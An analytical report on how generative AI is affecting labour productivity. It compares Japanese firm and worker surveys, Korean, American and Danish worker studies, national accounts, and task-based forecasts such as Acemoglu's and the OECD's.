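In March 2026, 34.5% of 10,312 Japanese firms told the research company Teikoku Databank that they used generative AI, according to Kyodo News (2026). The share was 63.6% among firms with over 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer. These figures are compatible with Morikawa's finding that 22% of workers used AI four months earlier, because a firm can count as a user even if only a minority of its staff use AI.

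Nearly 90% of the firms using AI reported benefits, and smaller firms seemed to benefit more than larger ones. The pattern for patents is the reverse, but both results can be right. A firm with five employees is unlikely to gain much from inventing AI, but it could use a chatbot to draft letters that it has nobody else to write. However, the reported benefits are managers' opinions, which have the same weakness as workers' estimates of their own gains.

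Payment records are firmer evidence of when firms started using generative AI. *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs* (Konishi and Kubo, 2026) uses the cloud accounting records of about 87,000 small and medium-sized firms from 2022 to 2025. Payments for generative AI jumped in many industries at once in early 2023. After that, industries with more advanced digital systems adopted it more. The records don't include free use of chatbots, and firms that do their accounts in the cloud probably use more digital tools than most, so the records are better evidence of timing than of the overall level of use.

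Morikawa's estimate that AI was already adding 0.2 points a year to labour productivity growth implies that the gains began well before ChatGPT. If instead most of the 1.4% level effect came from generative AI and built up from early 2023, it took less than three years. AI would then have added about 0.5 points a year, a large amount for an economy growing as slowly as Japan's.

### Growth in the national accounts

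Potential growth is the rate at which an economy's capacity to produce expands, with booms and slumps smoothed out. The Cabinet Office estimates Japan's potential growth at about 0.4% a year for 2023 to 2025, according to Kumano's (2026) analysis of AI and interest rates, *AI普及で中立金利はいずれ上がる*.

One reason for the low figure is that people work fewer hours. *ＧＤＰギャップ／潜在ＧＤＰの推計方法について* (Namiki, 2026), a Cabinet Office paper on how the office makes its estimate, shows that shorter hours have lowered potential growth ever since the mid-1990s. More women and older people have taken jobs, often with short hours, and overtime has declined. The Bank of Japan's separate estimate shows almost the same pattern.

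Potential growth therefore understates how fast output per hour is rising. If output grows by 0.4% in a year and total hours fall by 0.3%, output per hour grows by about 0.7%.

*Can AI Revive Japan's Productivity?* (Nomura, 2026), a research note from Keio University, projects TFP growth of 0.5% a year between 2020 and 2040 if present policies continue. This is a model's baseline, which Nomura checks against long-run trends, and it is slightly too high because the pandemic depressed output in 2020. Morikawa's projection of 0.2 points of TFP growth from AI would be about two-fifths of this baseline. The national accounts are compatible with AI contributing that much or nothing.

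The Cabinet Office's method of estimating TFP makes a recent gain especially hard to detect. The remainder left by growth accounting rises and falls with the business cycle, so the office smooths it to get a trend. Smoothing spreads a sudden gain over several years, and new data change the latest part of the trend most. If AI had raised Japan's productivity by half a per cent in 2025, the estimate of potential growth would show only part of that gain so far.

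Recent growth has been somewhat faster. The Cabinet Office's 2026 economic white paper puts real GDP growth at 0.5% in fiscal 2024 and 0.8% in fiscal 2025. In April to June 2026, real GDP rose by 0.4% from the previous quarter, the third quarterly rise in a row, according to MURC's *2026／2027 年度短期経済見通し（2026 年 9 月）（2 次 QE 反映後）* (2026).

GDP has also moved above its estimated potential. The Cabinet Office's *2026 年４－６月期ＧＤＰ１次速報後のＧＤＰギャップの推計結果について* (2026) puts the gap at 0.7% in the same quarter, up from 0.1% in July to September 2025. The gap alone can't distinguish strong demand from a sudden rise in the country's capacity due to AI. Economists usually read a positive gap as a sign of strong demand, but a sudden rise in capacity would also produce one at first, because the smoothed trend would lag behind.

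### What Japan earns from the AI boom abroad

Demand is a plausible explanation because Japan sells equipment to the companies that make AI chips, and those sales raise its output whether or not Japanese workers use AI.

Matsuzaki, Miyabe and Naono (2026), in *ＡＩの進歩が我が国経済・産業に与える影響*, a Cabinet Office staff paper, describe how this works. Japanese chipmakers lag behind those of Taiwan and South Korea in the most advanced chips, so they get little of the new demand directly. But Japan makes many of the machines that chip factories need, mostly for forming circuits on silicon wafers, and exports nearly all of them. Sales to Taiwan and South Korea have grown since 2024, but those to China have recently fallen. Japanese firms also supply power equipment for data centres, and they have gained sales of older types of chip, such as those in cars, as foreign rivals concentrate on AI.

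Export orders like these can raise measured productivity. If a factory that makes chip equipment has been running below capacity, and new orders let it produce 10% more with the same staff and hours, its output per hour rises by 10%. The Cabinet Office adjusts its capital figures for how fully factories use their equipment, which should keep much of this gain out of TFP if the adjustment is accurate.

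The machinery industry makes this equipment and is also one of Japan's heavier users of AI. If its output per hour grows faster than other industries', either foreign orders or its use of AI could explain the difference. Morikawa's surveys have an advantage here because respondents report what AI does for their own tasks, so the results don't rely on the industry's output.

In its July outlook, *経済・物価情勢の展望（2026 年７月）* (2026), the Bank of Japan expects the same global demand for AI to support growth and push up the price of chips. According to Reuters' (2026) summary of the full report, the bank expects AI to raise productivity and restrain prices in the medium to long term, as workers and firms adapt. In the short term, it thinks the investment boom will probably push prices up by more than productivity gains hold them down. This forecast is about inflation and is consistent with a productivity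 gain as small as Morikawa's.

### Why the forecasts are higher

Forecasts for Japan from the Daiwa Institute of Research are well above Morikawa's 0.3 points a year. Tamura, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *AI 活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？*, estimate that AI will add between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the ten years to 2034. They adapt projections from the OECD, which have this basic structure:

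**level effect = gain per worker × exposure × share of firms using AI**

The gain per worker is 30%. Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could make more efficient. A firm counts as using AI only if it has built AI into its core operations, which 1.9% of Japanese firms had done in 2024. Teikoku Databank's figure is much higher, at 34.5%, mainly because using a chatbot to summarise documents doesn't meet the stricter definition.

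| Daiwa scenario | Exposure | Firms using AI in 2034 | Simple product, points a year | Daiwa's estimate, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 0.5 | mid-20s % | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| With physical AI | 0.8 | mid-20s % | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| With physical AI and faster adoption | 0.8 | about 40% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

In the first row, adoption rises by about 23 percentage points, and 30% × 0.5 × 23% is 3.5% over ten years, or 0.35 points a year. Daiwa's published estimates are roughly one and a half times these products, which is about what one would expect if firms add equipment as their output grows. Dividing the products by a labour share of 0.6, which converts TFP to labour productivity, gives 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 points a year.

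The spread of AI in the first scenario looks modest, given that 22% of Japanese workers already use it. The forecast is higher than Morikawa's because each user gains more. With an exposure of 0.5 and a gain of 30%, a worker in a firm that uses AI becomes 15% more productive, compared with the 6.2% that users reported in 2025. The assumed gain on each task is not far above the survey's 24%. The big difference is in the share of work done with AI, which is half in Daiwa's scenario and 16% in the survey. If that share were 16%, Daiwa's forecast of 0.5 points would fall to less than 0.2.

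People may come to use AI for half their work. Among the machinery workers who used it in both 2024 and 2025, the share of tasks they used it for rose from 13.3% to 17.6%. At that pace, they would reach half in another seven or eight years. But they were early users whose jobs probably suited AI, and those who started later used it for only 8% of their work. Daiwa's lowest figure therefore seems possible by 2034 if more firms use AI and people use it for much more of their work.

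The higher scenarios are harder to accept. They add physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls, and assume that some form of AI could help with every task in farming and manufacturing. In the second scenario, physical AI contributes an extra 0.4 points a year, or about 4% after ten years. By Morikawa's survey method, robots now raise labour productivity in the machinery industry by about 2%. AI-controlled machines would need to have twice that effect across the whole economy within a decade.

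The Japanese government has made a smaller claim based on the same OECD projections. According to Tamura and colleagues, it assumes that faster adoption of AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, a figure that comes from the difference between the OECD's middle and high scenarios. This would be in addition to what AI would contribute without faster adoption.

In Nomura's more optimistic scenario, Japan's TFP growth rises from 0.5% to 1.1% a year. The next table compares that 0.6-percentage-point increase with the other estimates, after converting Daiwa's to TFP using a labour share of 0.6.

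| Estimate | Addition to TFP growth, points a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Morikawa, from worker surveys | 0.2 | next several years |
| Daiwa, generative AI | 0.3 | to 2034 |
| Daiwa, with physical AI | 0.5 | to 2034 |
| Daiwa, with physical AI and faster adoption | 0.9 | to 2034 |
| Keio, wide use of new technology | 0.6 | 2020–2040 |

Keio's figure covers much more than AI. Nomura's model introduces 167 groups of technologies together, from smart factories to services for older people, and lets gains in one industry spread to its suppliers and customers. AI accounts for 132 trillion yen of the 257 trillion yen increase in value added. If AI's share of the TFP gain were similar, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year, the same as in Daiwa's lowest scenario.

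Nomura describes the scenario as conditional, not as a forecast. It requires cheap and reliable electricity, more investment within Japan and the removal of structural obstacles to that investment. Some of the assumptions about individual technologies come from published research and experts, and others from generative AI. In the scenario, GDP grows by 1.5% a year between 2020 and 2040, against 0.5% under present policies. Growth was 0.5% and 0.8% in the last two fiscal years, closer to the lower path.

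## Whether time saved becomes output: worker surveys in Korea, the United States and Denmark

Morikawa surveyed Japanese workers about how much more efficient AI makes them, but not about whether they produce more as a result. The Bank of Korea asked Korean workers about the time they saved and the amount of work they completed, and found no link between the two. Surveys in the United States track how the time saved has grown since 2024, and a Danish study looks for its effects in official records of pay and hours.

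### Potential and realised gains

Suppose an office worker with a 40-hour week uses AI to finish her usual work in 38.5 hours. If she spends the other hour and a half on more work of the same kind, her output rises by 3.9%, which is her potential gain.

Her realised gain is the actual rise in her output per hour, which depends on what she does with the time she saves. If she takes longer breaks, the gain is zero, because she produces the same amount and her employer still records 40 hours. The gain is also zero if she spends the time on chores that AI has created, as teachers do when they check homework for signs of a chatbot, because these chores don't add to output. If she goes home early and her employer records the shorter week, her output per hour rises by the full 3.9%, although her total output doesn't change.

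National estimates that start from time saved or efficiency, including the Japanese ones, are estimates of the potential gain.

### The Korean survey

The Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025 and weighted the answers to match the workforce by occupation, age and sex. Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does adopting AI raise productivity?"), report that 51.8% had used generative AI for work and that it cut users' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

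*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), an English-language paper on the same survey, explains that the 3.8% saving is the average for the 37.4% of workers who had used AI for work in the previous week, not for all of the 51.8%. Across the whole workforce, the saving is therefore 0.374 × 3.8%, or 1.4% of working time.

Suh, Oh and Yoon use a production function to convert this into a potential productivity gain of about 1.0%, which is lower because labour is only one input. They call the 1.0% an upper bound because it assumes people put all the time they save into production. South Korea's GDP grew by 3.9% between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, so AI could in theory account for up to a quarter of that growth.

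The savings were uneven. About half of users reported little or no change in their working time, while a small group saved more than 20%. For a typical user, one task accounted for about 70% of the time saved. People who used AI more than the median user saved more time, as did people with fewer years in their job.

### Time saved and work done

To measure changes in output, the bank asked AI users how much work they did compared with before they had AI. They answered for each task on a scale where 100 meant no change and 120 meant a fifth more work. Suh, Oh and Yoon averaged each person's answers and found zero correlation between that average and the time the person had saved.

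If people put all their saved time into similar work, each 1% of time saved should come with roughly 1% more output. The regression estimate is 0.01%, with a margin of error of about 0.33 percentage points either way. On these data, people are very unlikely to be converting all their saved time into output, but they could still be converting up to a third of it. Errors in people's answers also weaken the measured link, so the true figure could be higher.

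AI could also have raised output even if the correlation between time saved and extra output is zero. Suppose two workers both become 10% more efficient. One does the same work in less time, and reports a time saving but no extra output. The other does 10% more work in the same hours, and reports extra output but no time saving. Their average output has risen by 5%, but a survey with many such workers could show no correlation, or even a negative one. The result is good evidence against assuming that saved time turns into output, but weaker evidence that AI has added nothing.

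Like the time savings, the extra work is self-reported, and Suh, Oh and Yoon warn that the answers may contain errors and biases. Oddly, according to Suh and Oh, 36% of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, and two-fifths of those said this was because they weren't used to it. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, for example by leaving out the work that AI now did for them.

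### Who turns saved time into output

Suh, Oh and Yoon report that saved time led to more output among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users of AI. For each 1% of time saved, output rose by 1.0 percentage points more for the self-employed than for employees, 0.7 points more for professionals than for office staff, and 0.5 points more for the half of users who used AI most than for the other half. The gain was also about 0.6 points larger for workers under 40 than for those over 50.

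These figures are differences between groups, so the change in output they imply depends on the starting point. The regression's reference worker is a female employee aged 50 to 64 who did not go to college, works in a manufacturer's office and uses AI relatively little. Her estimated output falls by 0.8% for each 1% of time saved, although the margin of error includes zero. The next table adds the published differences to this estimate.

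| Worker | Change in output per 1% of time saved |
|---|---|
| Reference worker | −0.8% |
| Same, but a heavier user of AI | −0.3% |
| Same, but a professional | −0.1% |
| Same, but self-employed | +0.3% |
| Self-employed professional who is a heavier user | +1.4% |

Being a professional or a heavier user is not enough on its own to make the estimate positive. The regression supports the claim that these groups turn saved time into output more readily than the reference group does, which is narrower than the claim Suh, Oh and Yoon make. Even the narrower claim is uncertain. Of the 32 such comparisons in the regression, seven pass the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about three. The results for the self-employed and professionals pass a stricter test than the result for heavier users does.

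The result for the self-employed is also the easiest to explain, because a self-employed translator who finishes early can take on another job and keep the fee, while a salaried one may only be given more work.

### Why the time might go to waste

Suh, Oh and Yoon give several explanations, including weak incentives. They cite an experiment in which professional illustrators produced better work per hour with AI, but many responded by working for less time, and some ended up with worse pictures.

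Another explanation is that firms have added AI to individual tasks without changing how work passes from one person to the next. AI saved more than a fifth of the time in only 4.4% of the tasks in the survey. If an analyst finishes a report on Tuesday instead of Wednesday but the manager still approves reports on Friday, the report waits longer for approval and the client gets it no sooner. Suh, Oh and Yoon compare the 51.8% of Korean workers who had used generative AI for work in 2025 with the 9.6% of firms that reported using AI in an official survey a year earlier. They take the gap as a sign that individuals have adopted AI without their employers reorganising around it.

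These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't measure approval delays or how firms organise work. Its evidence on leisure is more direct. Suh and Oh calculate that AI raised the share of users' work time spent on breaks and other leisure by 1.3 percentage points, and they conclude that this is the main use of the time saved. In a 40-hour week, however, 1.3 points is about half an hour, or a third of the hour and a half that users save. If users used some of the remaining time to go home earlier, their output per hour rose even if their total output did not.

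### The American surveys

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have measured generative AI use in the United States since August 2024 through a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. In November 2024 they began asking those who had used AI for work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The question holds the amount of work fixed, so the answers measure time saved rather than extra output.

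The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that generative AI users saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average saving was 1.4%.

Bick, Blandin and Deming then used a standard production function to convert the savings into a national figure:

**potential national gain = labour's share of income × average time saved, weighted by pay**

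Savings by better-paid workers count for more, as in Morikawa's earnings-weighted estimate, which gives a potential gain of 1.1%. An unweighted saving of 1.4%, multiplied by a labour share of 0.6, would give only about 0.8%. Much of the difference probably comes from AI users earning more than other workers.

From the 1.1%, they calculate that people are 33% more productive in each hour that they use AI, and they note that this is in line with several experiments. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people reported their use of AI in broad ranges, and the share of all working hours that involved AI could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.4%. Dividing 1.1% by the midpoint of that range gives 33%, but dividing it by the lower bound gives 85%, and by the upper bound 20%.

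The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the newest figures, from the second quarter of 2026. It found that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, and that AI assisted with 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows that the time saved has risen too.

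| Quarter | Share of all US working hours saved |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% |

Time saved grew by about half, while the share of workers using AI grew by about two-fifths over a slightly longer period. Most of the increase therefore came from new users, as in Japan. If time saved still converts to output at the late-2024 rate, a saving of 2.2% implies a potential national gain of about 1.7%, up 0.6 points in a year and a half, or roughly 0.4 points a year.

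Small changes to the survey can shift its estimates by nearly as much as a year's growth in AI use. The first published results showed that about 23% of workers used AI weekly in late 2024. Bick and colleagues later changed the order of the questions and revised the 2024 figures, raising their estimate of weekly use for the third quarter to 28%.

The American surveys have no equivalent of the Korean question about output. Bick, Blandin and Deming themselves warn that workers may take the saved time as leisure if their employers don't know about it.

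A newer study of nearly 14,000 workers gives some support to the idea of bottlenecks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each person the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly did with AI. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In two-fifths of tasks, more than 20% of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but the share never exceeds 70% in any task. So when work passes through several people, some of them are likely to do their part without AI.

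People may use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. Those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks. The difference could arise because keener users started first, so Bick and colleagues also look at people whose other tasks are ones where AI is popular. These people are more likely to use AI for a given task, even compared with others in the same broad occupation. This suggests that learning to use AI for one task makes it easier to use for the next.

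### The Danish records

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours, which provide a check that doesn't depend on workers' opinions.

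In the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported an average time saving of 3% and no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an update, follows the records to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and reaches the same conclusion. It rules out average effects larger than 2%, compared with 1% in the first version.

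They compare how the pay of chatbot users and non-users changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Comparing only levels of pay would have been misleading. Users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users without such encouragement, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed, so it was due entirely to selection.

The result holds even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. It also holds for workplaces, since those that encouraged chatbots changed their total hours of work by no more than 2% compared with those that didn't.

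However, pay doesn't necessarily rise in line with output. If users became 3% more productive and employers passed on half of that, pay would rise by 1.5%, a rise too small for the study to rule out. Employers could also keep the whole gain. Looking at firms' sales would help, but Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so their results can't show whether firms produced more with the same staff.

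The records provide better evidence on hours. If users had gone home early with all the time they saved, their recorded hours should have fallen by about 3%. The study rules out a fall that large, provided that employers record such changes. Most users (85%) said they spent some of the saved time on other tasks, while about 30% reported spending more time on the same tasks and fewer than 10% reported taking more breaks or leisure.

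The Danish result is hard to reconcile with the Korean finding that people mostly take the time saved as leisure. Working habits may differ between the countries, but the surveys also asked different questions. The Korean figure comes from people's accounts of how they divide their hours, whereas Danes who took more breaks had to say so directly in a survey run with a government office.

Moving to other tasks doesn't guarantee more output either, because some of those tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Around 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% was fitting chatbots into the workplace. Fitting them in may raise output later, like other investments, but teachers' work on detecting AI-written homework probably won't.

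The one change Humlum and Vestergaard found in the records was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out, often to a better-paid one. The movers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. People often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth. There were also too few movers to affect average earnings.

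### Comparing the four countries

| Country and date | Share of workers using AI | Saving or gain per user | Average over all workers | Implied national effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, November 2025 | 22.3% | 6.2% more efficient | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| South Korea, May–June 2025 | 37.4% in the past week (51.8% ever) | 3.8% of time | 1.4% | 1.0% at most |
| United States, November 2024 | about 23% in the past week (before revision) | 5.4% of hours | 1.4% | 1.1% |
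| United States, April–June 2026 | 39.2% in the past week | about 5.5% of hours | 2.2% | about 1.7%, using the 2024 conversion |
| Denmark, late 2024 (11 occupations) | 41–93% ever, depending on the employer's policy | 3% of time | no estimate | no estimate |

The national effects of 1.4% for Japan and 1.0% for South Korea are not directly comparable, because Japan's is a gain in labour productivity, whereas the Korean and American figures are already adjusted for labour being only one input. Multiplying Japan's figure by a labour share of 0.6 gives about 0.8%, slightly below South Korea's.

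The shares of workers using AI differ even more in what they measure. According to MLex's *Just over half of South Korean workers use generative AI* (2025), the Bank of Korea described its 51.8% as about twice the American figure of 26.5%. But the Korean figure counts everyone who had ever used generative AI for work, while the American survey, taken more than six months earlier, asked whether people use it for their job. The gap is much smaller for use in the past week, which was 37.4% among Koreans in mid-2025, compared with 28.2% among Americans in the third quarter of 2024 and 39.2% in mid-2026. Morikawa's question covers AI in general, not only generative AI.

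The Danish survey covered only occupations that suit chatbots, which account for about a fifth of the country's working hours. Even if everyone in them saved 3% of their working time, that would be 0.6% of all hours worked in Denmark. Users in other occupations would add to this.

The time saved per hour of use is easier to compare. Korean users spend five to seven hours a week with AI and save an hour and a half, or about 13 to 18 minutes per hour of use. The American figures for mid-2026 work out to about 21 minutes, and the Japanese ones to about 23, assuming that a share of tasks takes up roughly the same share of time. By workers' own accounts, an hour of AI use saves about as much time in Japan as in the United States. The potential gain is smaller in Japan mainly because fewer people use AI.

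## Projections built up from task savings, country by country

Economists have also forecast AI's effect on productivity by adding up the savings on individual tasks. They multiply the gains found in experiments by the estimated share of the economy's work that AI could help with, and then by a guess at how much of that work firms will actually do with AI. For the United States, most of the forecasts lie between less than 0.1 and about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, even though their formulas are nearly the same.

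### Hulten's theorem

The step from one task to a whole country relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. A small cost saving in one activity raises national TFP by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy:

**rise in national TFP = activity's share of the economy × cost saving in that activity**

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of a country's GDP, and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The country can do the same bookkeeping and have resources worth 0.2% of GDP left over, so its TFP rises by 0.2%. If AI makes other activities cheaper too, their contributions are added to this.

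The theorem is convenient because forecasters who use it don't need to predict which workers will move to which jobs, as long as the savings are small, markets are competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output. When bookkeeping gets cheaper, some firms will buy more of it and some bookkeepers will move to other jobs. But in a competitive economy, a worker adds about as much to output in one job as in the next best one, so moving a few people changes total output very little.

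### Acemoglu's calculation

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the United States over ten years.

The calculation starts with exposure, the share of the economy's work that AI can do or speed up. This share is about 19.9%, weighting each task by its pay. The figure comes from researchers who rated the tasks in an American database of occupations by whether a language model could make them much quicker to do.

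Even when AI can do a task, using it may cost more than it saves. Acemoglu borrows an estimate from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which found that AI would save money in 23% of the tasks it could do. If AI could do 19.9% of the economy's work, firms would then use it for 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all work.

The saving on each task comes from two experiments. AI raised productivity by 14% in customer service and 40% in professional writing, an average of 27%. This saving applies only to labour, which makes up 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.

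Making 4.6% of the economy's work 14.4% cheaper raises TFP by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Many later papers quote 0.7% because the April 2024 draft used a labour share of 57%. The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain at no more than 0.71%.

Acemoglu suspects that even this estimate is too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In harder work, such as diagnosing a patient, the right decision depends on context and there may be no objective result to learn from, so the savings should be smaller.

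### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and get 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The next table uses the comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% would become if only one input changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
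|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that work where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

Exposure makes the most difference, and Aghion and Bunel's case is weakest there. Their 60% comes from a study that looks at the abilities an occupation requires instead of rating its tasks. A nurse has to understand speech, which AI can do, but that doesn't mean AI can do most of a nurse's work. Two studies that rate tasks directly, including the one Acemoglu uses, put exposure at just under 20%. Aghion and Bunel also acknowledge that their 60% is a share of tasks, and they have to assume the share of GDP is similar.

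Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with yet another definition of exposure. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about the share of exposed tasks in which AI would save money. The 23% figure reflects costs at the time of the computer-vision study, so using it in a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI won't get any cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by about 22% a year, as they have recently, the same study implies that AI would save money in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. They add that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI, which has a much wider range of uses.

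Their estimate of the labour saving includes an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow. For customer-service staff, they use the 25% gain reached after a few months of using AI, instead of the 14% gain in the first month.

Combining Acemoglu's exposure estimate with Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs gives 0.199 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.57, or 2.3% over ten years, which is a little over 0.2 points a year. Given the evidence available in 2024, this figure is easier to defend than either published result. It may be too low now, because the exposure ratings describe the language models of 2023.

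Aghion and Bunel also base a forecast on the effects of earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster when electricity spread in the 1920s than it had before the First World War. In the United States, it grew 0.8 points a year faster during the digital boom of 1996 to 2007 than in the decade before. They expect AI to raise annual growth by a similar amount over the next ten years. But this method attributes the whole acceleration in each period to electricity or computers, although other factors may have contributed.

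### The OECD's projections, industry by industry

A team of OECD economists applies the same idea to each industry separately. They calculate an industry's TFP gain over ten years by multiplying the gain on each task, exposure, and the rise in the share of firms using AI. Daiwa later adapted their method for Japan, using the same three inputs.

The team puts the gain on each task at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. Unlike Acemoglu, the team doesn't multiply this by labour's share. It counts the whole gain as TFP, because a worker who finishes a task in less time also uses the desk and computer for less time. With Acemoglu's labour share, this choice alone would nearly double the result.

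Exposure is between 50 and 80% in industries such as finance, software and professional services, and between 10 and 30% in farming, mining and construction. These figures depend partly on whether AI means the language models of 2023 on their own or with software built around them.

If AI can help with half of the tasks in banking, and the share of banks using it rises by 40 percentage points, banking's TFP grows by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, over ten years. In construction, with a tenth of tasks exposed and the same rise in adoption, the gain is 1.2%. When the team adds up the industries, they also count how builders benefit from cheaper banking. In some scenarios, they allow for a loss if industries with slow productivity growth take up more of the economy.

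Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate in *Miracle or Myth?* that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Their later paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 65 American industries and raises the upper TFP estimate to 0.9 points.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extend the method to the other large rich countries. They assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most firms have it. Since nobody knows how steep AI's curve will be, they use the curves of three earlier technologies. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity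 Divide*, give the rise in American adoption that each curve implies.

| Scenario | AI spreads like | Rise in US adoption | AI's abilities | Addition to labour productivity growth in G7 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | electricity | 23 points | language models of 2023 | 0.2–0.4 points a year |
| Medium | computers and the internet | 40 points | with extra software | 0.5–1.0 points a year |
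| Fast | mobile phones | 60 points | with extra software | 0.8–1.3 points a year |

The projected gains for the United States and Britain range from 0.4 percentage points a year in the slow scenario to 1.3 in the fast one. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to an OECD report quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, so even the smallest gain in the medium scenario would nearly double that rate. In the fast scenario, AI would add about as much to US productivity growth as digital technology did between 1995 and 2005, which was 1 to 1.5 points a year.

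### Why Japan comes near the bottom

Japan's projected gain is 0.2 to 0.8 points a year, the same as Italy's. In the medium scenario, it is about half the American figure. Morikawa's survey-based projection of 0.3 points is towards the lower end of this range.

In the G7 study, Filippucci and colleagues give two reasons why AI would raise productivity less in Japan than in the United States. First, the industries where AI helps most make up a smaller share of Japan's economy. The five most exposed, including finance and professional services, produce about 15% of its output, compared with a quarter in the United States. Second, Japanese firms are likely to adopt AI more slowly. Filippucci and colleagues expect adoption to reach 15 to 50% by 2034 in Japan, Italy and France, against 30 to about 60% in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.

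Industry mix can explain only a small part of the gap. If AI can help with 65% of tasks in the five most exposed industries and 20% elsewhere, overall exposure is 31% in the United States and 27% in Japan, about a seventh lower. These assumed shares are the midpoints of the OECD's ranges for its most and least exposed industries. Most of the difference must therefore come from adoption. The OECD team reached the same conclusion about countries in general in a later study that separated the two causes.

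Adoption is also the input the team knows least about for Japan. Japan had no comparable survey of firms that use AI in their core operations, so the team estimated adoption from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. A country that starts low on an S-shaped adoption curve can still be well behind ten years later, so an error in the starting figure could change the projection a lot. If Japanese firms already use AI more than the team estimated, the country's projected gain is too low.

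### What trade changes

A country can gain from AI that other countries use. If AI makes American software cheaper, a Japanese firm can buy more of it with the same export earnings, even if the firm's own productivity hasn't changed. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) feed their industry estimates into a model of world trade to include such effects. They measure real income per head, which depends on import and export prices as well as on how much a country produces.

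In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per head across the OECD and G20 countries. The gains are about 50% larger on average if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40% smaller if it spreads as slowly as electricity did. The United States is near the top of the range, and so is South Korea, where conditions for adopting AI are good.

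In the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, trade accounts for up to half of the total gain. But a country can't rely on other countries' AI alone. The team also modelled what would happen to each country if it alone didn't adopt AI. Its imports would get cheaper, but its export earnings would fall because competing products on world markets would get cheaper too. The loss is greatest for countries that sell finance, software and similar services.

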